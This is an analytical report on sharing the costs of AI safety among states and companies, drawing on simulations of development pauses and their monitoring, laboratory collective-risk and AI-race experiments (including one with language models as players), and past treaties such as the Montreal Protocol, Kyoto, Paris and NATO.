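Free riding cuts spending roughly in half when there are two states and eliminates it when there are five. It also raises the level of risk at which states start to spend, from about 2.4 per cent for two states cooperating to about 4.7 per cent for two states acting separately. If the risk lies between those levels, the two states would spend only under an agreement.

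Actual spending seems to be far below even the amounts modelled without cooperation. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022, and that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. Spending and staff have surely grown since then, and these figures leave out delay. Still, $50 million is what American agencies would pay to avoid five deaths, and a thousand times as much would be less than 0.2 per cent of American GDP.

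If a large state would gain from spending several per cent of its GDP on AI safety even when nobody else contributed, free riding can't explain why it spends almost nothing. Its officials may think the risk is small or doubt that money would reduce it. A cost-sharing formula wouldn't change their minds, but research that measures what safety spending achieves might help more. Or the government may fear that safety measures would make it lose the lead in AI. An agreement can help with this, but its most important terms would be about who slows down and when.

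### A leader and a follower

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates two states, a leader and a follower, and compares what happens when one or both hold back. The simulation starts when the leader has an AI that can automate the engineering of other AI systems. It ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets there in 18 months.

Using an AI model of a given capability creates a hazard every month, and training a stronger one adds a further hazard. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both hazards. A year of it at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

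The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

The inputs are judgements about a scenario. Gan took the 18 months, the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that example, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent if a single leader develops AI at full speed. The six-month gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind, but the other figures have no comparable support. Gan also assumed the follower's safety knowledge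 grows half as fast as the leader's.

Gan also considers two assumptions about how the danger ends, which he calls closure rules. Under first-arrival closure, the first state to reach the final level ends the danger from both, for example by intervening to stop the other. Under independent closure, each state's systems remain dangerous until that state reaches the final level itself.

### When only the leader holds back

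| Policy | Probability of catastrophe, first-arrival closure | Independent closure |
|---|---|---|
| Both states race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader develops slowly throughout, with more safety research | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
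| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

Under a national risk ceiling, the leader slows down whenever its monthly risk would exceed a limit and moves the freed computing power into safety research. This raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent if a follower keeps racing, although it would lower the probability from 75 to 65 per cent if there were no follower.

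The problem arises because the monthly risk is highest near the end, so the ceiling delays the leader when both states have very capable systems. The follower almost catches up, and the world spends longer with two dangerous programmes. The follower's systems account for 13 percentage points of the risk in an open race and 47 under the ceiling. A leader that spreads its restraint over the whole period does much better. In the best such case, it puts 5 per cent of its computing power into capability research and 25 per cent into safety, and the probability falls to 41 per cent.

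The effect of a pause also depends on how the leader uses its computing power. If it moves its research computing power into safety, it learns more than twice as fast as usual, and a 12-month pause lowers the probability to 29 per cent. If it gives all its computing power to customers instead, the probability is 71 per cent, and the follower overtakes it.

If both states pause for 12 months, the probability is 27 per cent under first-arrival closure, only two points lower than when the leader pauses alone. The second state's restraint adds little because the leader will still arrive first, and its systems account for most of the remaining danger. But pausing alone for 12 months uses up the leader's whole lead, so it can't pause for longer without being overtaken. A mutual pause can last longer because it preserves the lead. The probability falls to 7 per cent with a mutual pause of 24 months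 and to 2.3 per cent with one of 36 months.

These gains depend heavily on the closure rule. With independent closure, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79 per cent probability of catastrophe, because the follower goes on to complete its own development with less safety knowledge. Under the same rule, sharing knowledge halves the probability that remains after a 12-month pause by the leader, from 94 per cent if the follower keeps its usual safety programme to 47 per cent if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

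Sharing capability research has the opposite effect. If the leader protects its methods well enough to halve diffusion, the follower needs 14.9 months to catch up. The leader can then pause for 15.2 months, and under first-arrival closure the probability of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 per cent. A treaty that requires states to share safety research would therefore work best if they could separate safety research from capability research, which is often hard.

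### How long a mutual pause can hold

Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a lagging state that secretly resumes development can catch up faster than it could have at the start, even though the capability gap hasn't changed. In Gan's simulation, the time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a one-year pause and 5.7 after a two-year pause.

To work out when the agreement fails, Gan gives each state a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A state that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and a state that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. Inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of m per month. If they discover it before the follower has caught up, the leader restarts, and both states get the racing payoff of 1.

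Suppose the follower needs w months to catch up. The chance that inspectors miss its programme for that long is exp(−mw). The follower does at least as well by complying if

exp(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − exp(−mw)) × 1 ≤ 2.5.

Therefore, m must be at least 0.383/w. At the start, when w is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032. Inspectors would then have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time, but that is enough to make cheating unattractive on average.

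Monitoring costs each state 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can't exceed about 0.056. The agreement therefore fails in month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Lowest m that deters cheating | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
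| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both states would do better by racing than by paying for the inspections.

How long the agreement holds changes a lot with the inputs. At half the monitoring cost, it holds until month 31.8, and at twice the cost it never starts. It holds until month 10.9 if a state needs two months to respond to a violation, and also if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. Extending the full-speed race from 18 to 36 months moves the end only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

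The agreement ends much sooner if the follower has more computing power of its own. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research is as productive as if it had only 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power, and the rest of its progress comes from diffusion. According to Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, China had about a fifth as much computing power as the United States. If both used it equally well, China's own research would proceed at about 45 per cent of the American rate. In a similar case of Gan's, with a rate of 42 per cent and the same six-month gap, the agreement holds only until month 2.5.

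The payoffs are also based on a lower risk from racing than the rest of the simulation. They use a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if both states race and 10 per cent if both pause, while the simulated risks are 80 and 2.3 per cent. With the simulated risks, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather fall behind than restart. Its threat to respond to a violation is therefore not credible, and the follower has no reason to comply. Safety research gradually makes restarting less dangerous, so an agreement becomes possible in month 6.1, but it fails again in month 10.4.

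Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after restarting on schedule at month 36. If only the final result matters, the follower gains much less from cheating than Gan's payoffs imply.

### Terms that make the agreement last longer

The agreement lasts longer if it requires both states to do the same safety research during the pause. In the simulation, this lowers the risk of a 36-month mutual pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in his payoffs. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 to each state instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and both are willing to pay more for monitoring. The agreement holds until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

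Matched safety research is a harmonised standard, but most of the extra work falls on the follower, whose safety programme was weaker. Gan doesn't subtract the cost of this work from the follower's payoff, but he finds that the agreement would still last longer than before if the wider inspections raised monitoring costs by up to 27 per cent.

A transfer could have a similar effect. Suppose the leader gives 0.2 from its payoff to the follower for as long as both comply, so that the follower gets 2.7 and the leader 2.3. By Gan's formulas, the agreement would then last until about month 26. The transfer helps because the follower has more to gain from cheating and would lose the payment if inspectors caught it.

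That result depends on Gan's assumption that the leader would need a fixed 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating. If growing computing power shortens this time too, the agreement without a transfer lasts until month 12.4, because the leader is now harder to deter. With the same transfer, it would last only until about month 2. So the payment should go to whichever state is more tempted to leave, which may not be the poorer or weaker one.

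### A common rule for companies

Both states in these simulations act as single developers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan applies the same technical assumptions to three companies racing in one country. Each company counts only a third of the danger it creates and hopes to win a large commercial prize by being early. A common rule limits the share of computing power that all three may use for capability research to the level that is best for them jointly.

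| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Months to the final level | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Winning the prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The second row amounts to a distributional rule under which the companies share the prize equally whatever their speed. They would then slow down almost as much as under the common rule, without any limit on research. Making each company bear the full danger of its own research while they still competed for the prize would help less, leaving a probability of 33 per cent. These results partly reflect Gan's choice to set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would use half of their computing power for research. If the danger at full speed is 25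 per cent instead of 75, sharing the prize closes 69 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 per cent in the main case.

A standard that covers only safety effort reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a limit on speed. If every company had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The companies would use the added safety to race faster, raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, would not slow the race.

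The common rule also assumes no foreign rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, companies that used only 0.06 per cent of their computing power for capability research would lose the lead to the foreign follower after about 13.6 months. They would have to use at least 0.85 per cent to stay ahead until the end. If they put the usual 5 per cent into safety, the safest capability share that keeps the lead is 2.5 per cent. The global probability of catastrophe is then 57 per cent under first-arrival closure, and the follower's systems account for more than half of it.

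## Experiments: how people and AI models share the cost of avoiding a disaster

The models so far assume that states choose whatever benefits them most. People may instead pay more than self-interest requires, or refuse to pay a share of the cost that they think is unfair, even if paying it would leave them better off. Economists have tested this in experiments where groups play for real money and risk losing it if they contribute too little to a common fund. Most of these games are framed around climate change, but one published in 2026 is about a race to develop AI.

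### A target the whole group must reach

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game on which many later experiments build. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, they simultaneously put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. If the account reaches €120 by the end, everyone keeps the money they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability they know from the start. The simplest way to reach the target is for everyone to pay €2 a round, which leaves each player with €20.

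| Probability of loss | Expected earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €20 | None |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 in 10 |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | Half |

When the probability of loss was 10 per cent, reaching the target cost more than it was worth, so players had good reason not to pay. At 90 per cent, each player stood to gain €16 on average if the group reached the target, yet half of the groups failed. A dispute over shares is unlikely to explain this, because all six players had the same amount of money and €20 each was the obvious division. More likely, players didn't trust one another to contribute, and a contribution is wasted if the others pay too little.

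### Unequal wealth and pledges

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added inequality to the game. They recruited 240 students in Magdeburg and set the probability of loss at 50 per cent. A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In half the groups, it took €2 a round from every player, and in the other half, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. Every group therefore had €36 in the account when the players began choosing, but each unequal group had three "rich" players with €40 left and three "poor" players with €28.

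The unequal groups still had to raise €84, or €28 for each pair of one rich and one poor player. A rich player who paid nothing more and took the risk could expect €20, so paying up to €20 was worthwhile. For a poor player, both figures were €14. Any division in which the rich player paid between €14 and €20 of the €28 therefore met the participation condition for both. An equal split of the remaining cost, at €14 each, was at the edge of this range. It left a rich player €6 better off than taking the risk and a poor player no better off.

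In half of the equal groups and half of the unequal ones, players also announced non-binding pledges of how much they would pay, once after the third round and again after the seventh.

| Groups | Reached the target without pledges | Reached it with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The unequal groups that failed raised only €93 on average, €27 short of the target. In successful unequal groups, rich and poor players each contributed about €20 over the whole game, including what the computer had taken. In failing groups, the poor contributed €18.17 and the rich only €12.83. The amount by which rich players fell short of €20 each made up about four-fifths of the missing €27.

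The unequal groups without pledges did fail partly over how to divide the cost. But half of the equal groups without pledges also failed, and they had no difference in wealth to argue about. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that inequality explains at most three of the eight failures among unequal groups without pledges. Even three may be too many, because with only ten groups of each kind, a drop from five successes to two could easily be chance. If inequality had no effect, a drop at least this large would still occur about 17 per cent of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test).

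Inequality also led to more waste. Without pledges, the unequal groups that missed the target paid in €15 more on average than the equal groups that missed it, and the extra money gave them no protection.

In the first round that players controlled, the rich paid an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that later failed. Tavoni and colleagues consider this early signal decisive. But the experimenters didn't decide which rich players would be generous, so groups with generous rich players might also have been more cooperative in other ways. After the game, 90 per cent of the poor players and 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more in the rounds that players controlled.

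The pledges seem to have helped unequal groups most, although the evidence is also fairly weak (a probability of 8.5 per cent that chance alone would produce such an improvement). Players largely kept their word. After their second pledge, unequal groups paid €31.80 in the last three rounds, compared with the €32.60 they had announced. Other forms of communication may work too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment with groups of three, seven and 11 people, in which some groups could exchange only minimal messages. It found that sharing feelings and expectations reversed inaction.

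Pledges can work in this game because nobody gains by breaking one if the group is exactly on course for €120. A player who withheld the last €2 would risk all their savings. In a race, by contrast, a competitor may gain most by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs.

### When the group succeeds but the poor pay more

Groups can also reach a target while dividing the cost in a way many people would call unfair. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, ran the game with 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, with a 90 per cent probability of loss. In some groups all six players received €40, while in others they received €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. All 24 equal groups and all 26 unequal groups in the analysis reached the target of €120.

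The table compares what the poorest and richest players paid with three standards of fairness that the experimenters considered.

| Division | Player with €20 pays | Player with €60 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | €20 | €20 |
| The same share of each player's money | €10 | €30 |
| Equal amounts left at the end | €0 | €40 |
| Actual average | About €14 | About €28 |

The richest players paid twice as much as the poorest but gave up only 47 per cent of their money, while the poorest gave up 71 per cent. Vicens and colleagues judged fairness mainly by the share of money each player gave up, which resembles ability to pay, and by that measure the poorest paid too much.

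The high probability of loss helps explain why they accepted this. A player with €20 could expect only €2 if the group failed, so contributing anything up to €18 was better than letting the group fail. In the Magdeburg game, where the probability of loss was 50 per cent, the poor had much less to gain from reaching the target and a stronger reason to hold out for a better division. If AI-developing states believed a disaster was very likely without an agreement, they might accept a wider range of cost-sharing formulas, including ones that favour the state with the most bargaining power.

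The level of risk can't explain the whole difference between the experiments' results. The equal groups in Barcelona played by the same rules as Milinski and colleagues' groups with a 90 per cent risk, only half of which succeeded. The visitors to the fair were more varied than the usual student participants, and they played seven years after the original results were published. Such large differences between populations make it risky to apply any one success rate to governments.

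Players may also face different risks. Vicens and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and others in which cooperation fell when richer players were less exposed to the disaster. A government that expected to suffer less than its rivals from an AI accident would have a similar reason to contribute less.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

Players in these games know that a total of €120 will protect them and €118 won't, but governments don't know how much investment in AI safety would be enough. With a known threshold, the contribution that brings the group up to it is very valuable because it secures protection, whereas with an uncertain one, a contribution anywhere in a wide range of totals only makes protection more likely.

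Suppose the six players each have €40 and face a 90 per cent probability of loss if they miss a threshold. The threshold could be anywhere from €60 to €180, with every value equally likely, so the average is still €120. An additional euro lowers the probability of missing the threshold by less than one percentage point, and one player pays it while all six benefit.

The group would do best to contribute about €143, which would give it a 69 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. Players who cared only about their own earnings would contribute about €74 in total, which would give them a 12 per cent chance. If each of them expected the others to contribute nothing, they would all contribute nothing.

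Laboratory evidence fits this calculation. Fear of crossing a known threshold makes players much more likely to cooperate, even when they don't know how bad the consequences would be. When they don't know where the threshold is, cooperation collapses. So groups can fail even when they agree about who should pay, because each member sees little benefit from its own additional contribution. For AI, research into how much protection a given safety measure provides might make an agreement easier to reach, but only if it narrowed the uncertainty considerably.

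### A race between two companies

In the climate games, contributing costs money but doesn't cause anyone to fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do when safety takes time. Participants were recruited online and matched in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

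In each round, both participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company that was further ahead when the race ended won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split it.

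A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The first two earnings columns in the table, calculated from the rules, show a participant's expected earnings if both companies always made the same choice. The third is for a nine-round race in which the participant chose Unsafe once and the rival never did.

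| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice, rival always Safe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 109 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 103 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 99 points | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, both participants would have done far better by always choosing Safe. But the probability of a setback rose with the number of times a participant chose Unsafe, so a single Unsafe choice could win the whole prize at little risk. In the nine-round race, that risk was only 10 per cent even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. This may be one reason people chose Unsafe so often.

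Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. They also expected attitudes to risk, which they measured in a separate gambling task, to influence how often people chose Unsafe, but found no clear link. They added the 10 per cent condition later, and 69 per cent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 34 per cent in the other two conditions combined. After the first round, the effect of the 10 per cent condition was not statistically significant once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

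The rival's last choice was a better predictor. When a participant had just chosen Safe and the two companies were in an average relative position, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. That would raise a 50 per cent probability to about 65 per cent.

The effect in the paper's title is less certain. If both participants had just chosen Safe, being a full step further ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant after controlling for first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant without that control (p = 0.113). After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and that the patterns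 don't establish what caused people's choices.

People were more likely to hold back when their rival did, which supports the logic of a mutual safety commitment. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments, although their experiment tested none of these. It also didn't test burden-sharing directly, because a setback harmed only the participant who had taken the risk. Participants therefore couldn't benefit from each other's caution the way one state benefits when another avoids a global disaster.

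### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the race. Over the first five rounds, the seven models in their main comparison chose Unsafe between 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) and 83 per cent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time. The human participants chose it 56 per cent of the time.

A model could choose Unsafe about as often as people did and still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time, but its rival's previous choice did little to predict its next move, whereas for people the rival's previous choice was the best predictor. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The experimenters grouped the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. All 11 appeared among the human participants, while nearly all of the sequences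 from the two Claude models fell into two.

The models' choices also depended on cues in their instructions. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the boldest, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. A simulated negotiation between AI models could therefore reach opposite results depending on how its designers described each country's leader.

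It is also unclear how well language models understand such games. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move changed the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected earnings. More capable models may do better.

The experimenters also ran races with three, four and five companies. The share of Unsafe choices was 16, 27 and 22 per cent for GPT-5-nano, and 84, 87 and 84 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. But adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these results can't show how the number of AI-developing states affects safety. Pham and colleagues say that language models should not replace human participants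 in such research.

### From players to governments

The stakes in all of these experiments were small. The students in Magdeburg earned €17.23 on average, and participants in the AI race could earn a bonus of up to £5. A government faces far greater losses, which could make it more careful, but it also has far more to gain from winning. Tavoni and colleagues accept that laboratory games oversimplify international politics, but argue that the games can still show which factors matter more than others. Pham and colleagues likewise defend the race game as a way to control conditions, not as a full model of an AI company.

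An individual also decides alone, while a government negotiates for people who may disagree with one another and can remove it from office. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes a version of the game that is closer to this, with 18 players divided into six "countries" of three. In game theory, a player using an extortionate strategy gives the other side just enough reason to cooperate while securing a larger share of the gains. If countries behave as the title suggests, a group could reach its target while its toughest negotiators paid the least.

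In the simulation game *Intelligence Rising*, participants represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu in a race towards radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. They came to think that companies and states are unlikely to contribute equally to safety, but that coordinating safety research could still be very important. They also observed that companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority internally.

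Cooperation usually required governments to step in, for example by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even when participants agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of states with opposing political systems. A treaty with this guarantee would set rules for sharing power instead of money. A state that expected to keep its independence after losing the race would have less reason to cut safety to win.

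This evidence is weaker than the laboratory results because it consists of the facilitators' own impressions. They don't report how many games showed each pattern, and they didn't run otherwise identical games with and without an agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, so its design may encourage participants to see the race as dangerous.

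Laboratory players also agree on the odds, because the experimenter tells them. In the original climate game, the share of successful groups ranged from none to half, depending only on the stated probability of loss. Two governments that disagree about the danger of AI may behave like players in different versions of the game. One might think the target is well worth its share of the cost, while the other sees no reason to pay anything.

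Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the original experiment, told IPS that groups that had failed could learn to reach the target if they played again. States can learn this way from smaller AI accidents, but not from a catastrophe that leaves them no chance to try again.

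## Earlier agreements: what cost-sharing did to the total

Governments have shared the cost of common aims for decades, with far more at stake than participants in laboratory experiments. But nobody can rerun a treaty under a different cost-sharing rule, so a rise or fall in the total may be due to the rule, or to a new technology or a war.

| Agreement | What members provide | How they divide it |
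|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Cuts in chemicals that destroy ozone | Later deadlines for developing countries, with richer countries paying their extra costs |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Cuts in greenhouse gases | Binding targets for industrialised countries only |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Cuts in greenhouse gases | Each country sets its own target |
| NATO | Military forces | Each ally pays for its own, with a target as a share of GDP |
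| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear inspections and other services | Fees based mainly on income, with relief for poorer members |

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol and its amendments required industrialised countries to phase out CFCs by 1996. Developing countries that used little of them had until 2010 and could increase their use in the first years. All countries eventually had the same duty, but the poorer ones could wait until others had developed alternatives.

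China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They joined after industrialised countries agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs through a Multilateral Fund. Every three years, the parties agree on a budget for the fund, starting from an expert panel's estimate of the total that developing countries need to comply.

The Multilateral Fund reports a budget of $160 million for 1991–1993 and between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period from 1994 to 2023. By 2025, donors had pledged a total of $5.1 billion. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* credits it with phasing out 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage each one does. Dividing the $4.5 billion in approved funding by that amount gives about $8,800 per weighted tonne.

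Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, and the ozone layer is recovering, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). IGSD, an environmental advocacy group, attributes much of the protocol's success to the Fund in its *Replenishment Report* (2023).

Trade measures gave countries another reason to join. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and export markets. In Barrett's coalition model, leaving becomes more attractive as membership grows, but a trade ban can reverse this because each new member leaves outsiders with fewer trading partners.

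CFCs were also fairly cheap to replace. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and they were already working on substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the United States would gain far more than it paid from cutting CFCs, even if no other country acted. The United States, the largest producer, therefore had no reason to free-ride.

These causes worked at the same time, so the record can't show how much each contributed. The best evidence that it mattered how costs were divided is how China and India acted, because both were large enough to undo much of other countries' work as their economies grew. But donors could cover the extra costs with about $170 million a year only because the substitutes were cheap.

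The Fund's task has become harder since 2016, when the parties agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals but warm the climate. The expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, or 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need.

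Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years, according to allAfrica. The 2024–2026 budget in UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1* was $965 million, including about $526 million in new contributions, so these have fallen by almost a third. Yet 176 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified the Kigali amendment. A good sharing rule may have helped to bring these countries in, but donors still aren't paying what the experts say is needed.

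### Kyoto and Paris

The UN climate convention of 1992 introduced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all countries have a duty to protect the climate, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its ability to pay. The principle does not specify how much weight each factor should have.

The choice of weights makes a large difference to each country's share. The United States has produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since industrialisation, and China about 15 per cent. But China now emits nearly a third of the yearly total, and the United States about an eighth. The United States would therefore pay more than China under a formula based on past emissions, but less under one based on current emissions.

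Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, describes climate change as an alliance problem in which countries differ in several ways, including vulnerability, past emissions and level of development. Each country argues for the burden-sharing principle that costs it least.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries accepted binding targets that averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 emissions for 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets, but industrialised countries could pay for emission cuts there and count them towards their own targets.

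Because of this division, the United States, the protocol's most important prospective member, never ratified it. In July 1997, before the final negotiations, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also setting commitments for developing countries. Canada later withdrew from the protocol.

All the countries that stayed in the agreement met their targets for the first period, some by buying emission credits. But several needed little effort to do so. Russia's emissions, for example, had dropped steeply when Soviet industry collapsed. Meanwhile, global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly because of growth in countries without targets. High compliance is therefore a poor guide to total emissions when an agreement sets no targets for the countries where emissions grow fastest.

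The Paris Agreement replaced this line with pledges that each country chooses for itself and renews every five years. Nearly every country joined, because none had to accept a share that others had set. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in 2026.

Zeckhauser calls the total cuts agreed in Paris "woefully insufficient", and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2024 than in 2015. The result resembles Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, in which individual commitments brought in as many people as a uniform commitment but raised much less money. But global emissions might have grown faster without the agreement, and the price of solar power has also affected them.

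Burden-sharing can't explain the whole difference in results between the ozone and climate agreements, because protecting the climate costs far more. In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries, and they reached that level two years late, largely with loans. The largest budget of the Multilateral Fund, which serves the ozone agreement, is about $320 million a year, roughly one three-hundredth as much. When protection is cheap, donors can pay every country that might otherwise refuse to take part. If AI safety requires long delays in development, its cost will be closer to that of cutting carbon dioxide than to that of replacing CFCs.

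### NATO's unequal burden

The United States has long spent a larger share of its income on defence than most of its NATO allies, although many of them are much closer to Russia. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained this difference by national interest alone.

They imagined two allies with the same income per person, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, where Big Atlantis has twice as many people. An extra unit of deterrence is therefore worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, but costs the same for both. If Big Atlantis supplied exactly twice as much as Little Atlantis, it would still want more, or its ally would want less. Big Atlantis therefore ends up paying a larger share of the costs than it receives of the benefits. The earlier example with incomes of 80 and 40 is an extreme case, because the richer state supplies everything.

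Olson and Zeckhauser tested this by ranking 14 allies by the size of their economies and by the share of income they spent on defence in 1964. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A correlation this high would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

There are so few countries that leaving one out can change the result. By the same method, the correlation falls to 0.36 without the United States, which is too weak to rule out chance. It rises to 0.73 without Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola and spent 7.7 per cent of its income on defence. Large countries also tend to have military interests outside the alliance, so their higher spending doesn't prove that the smaller ones were free riding.

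The part of the study on common infrastructure is more useful for treaty design. NATO's members shared the cost of pipelines, supply depots and other common facilities by negotiated percentages. The table, calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's data for 1960, compares these percentages with what the allies spent on their own forces.

| Ally | Share of allied income | Share of military budgets | Share of infrastructure costs |
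|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Germany | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

For infrastructure, smaller allies generally paid a larger share of their income than bigger ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. One reason is that the facilities were in continental Europe and became the property of the host countries. But Olson and Zeckhauser put more weight on the sharing rule. An ally that pays 10 per cent of every bill gets $10 worth of infrastructure for each dollar it spends, so it has much less reason to limit its spending.

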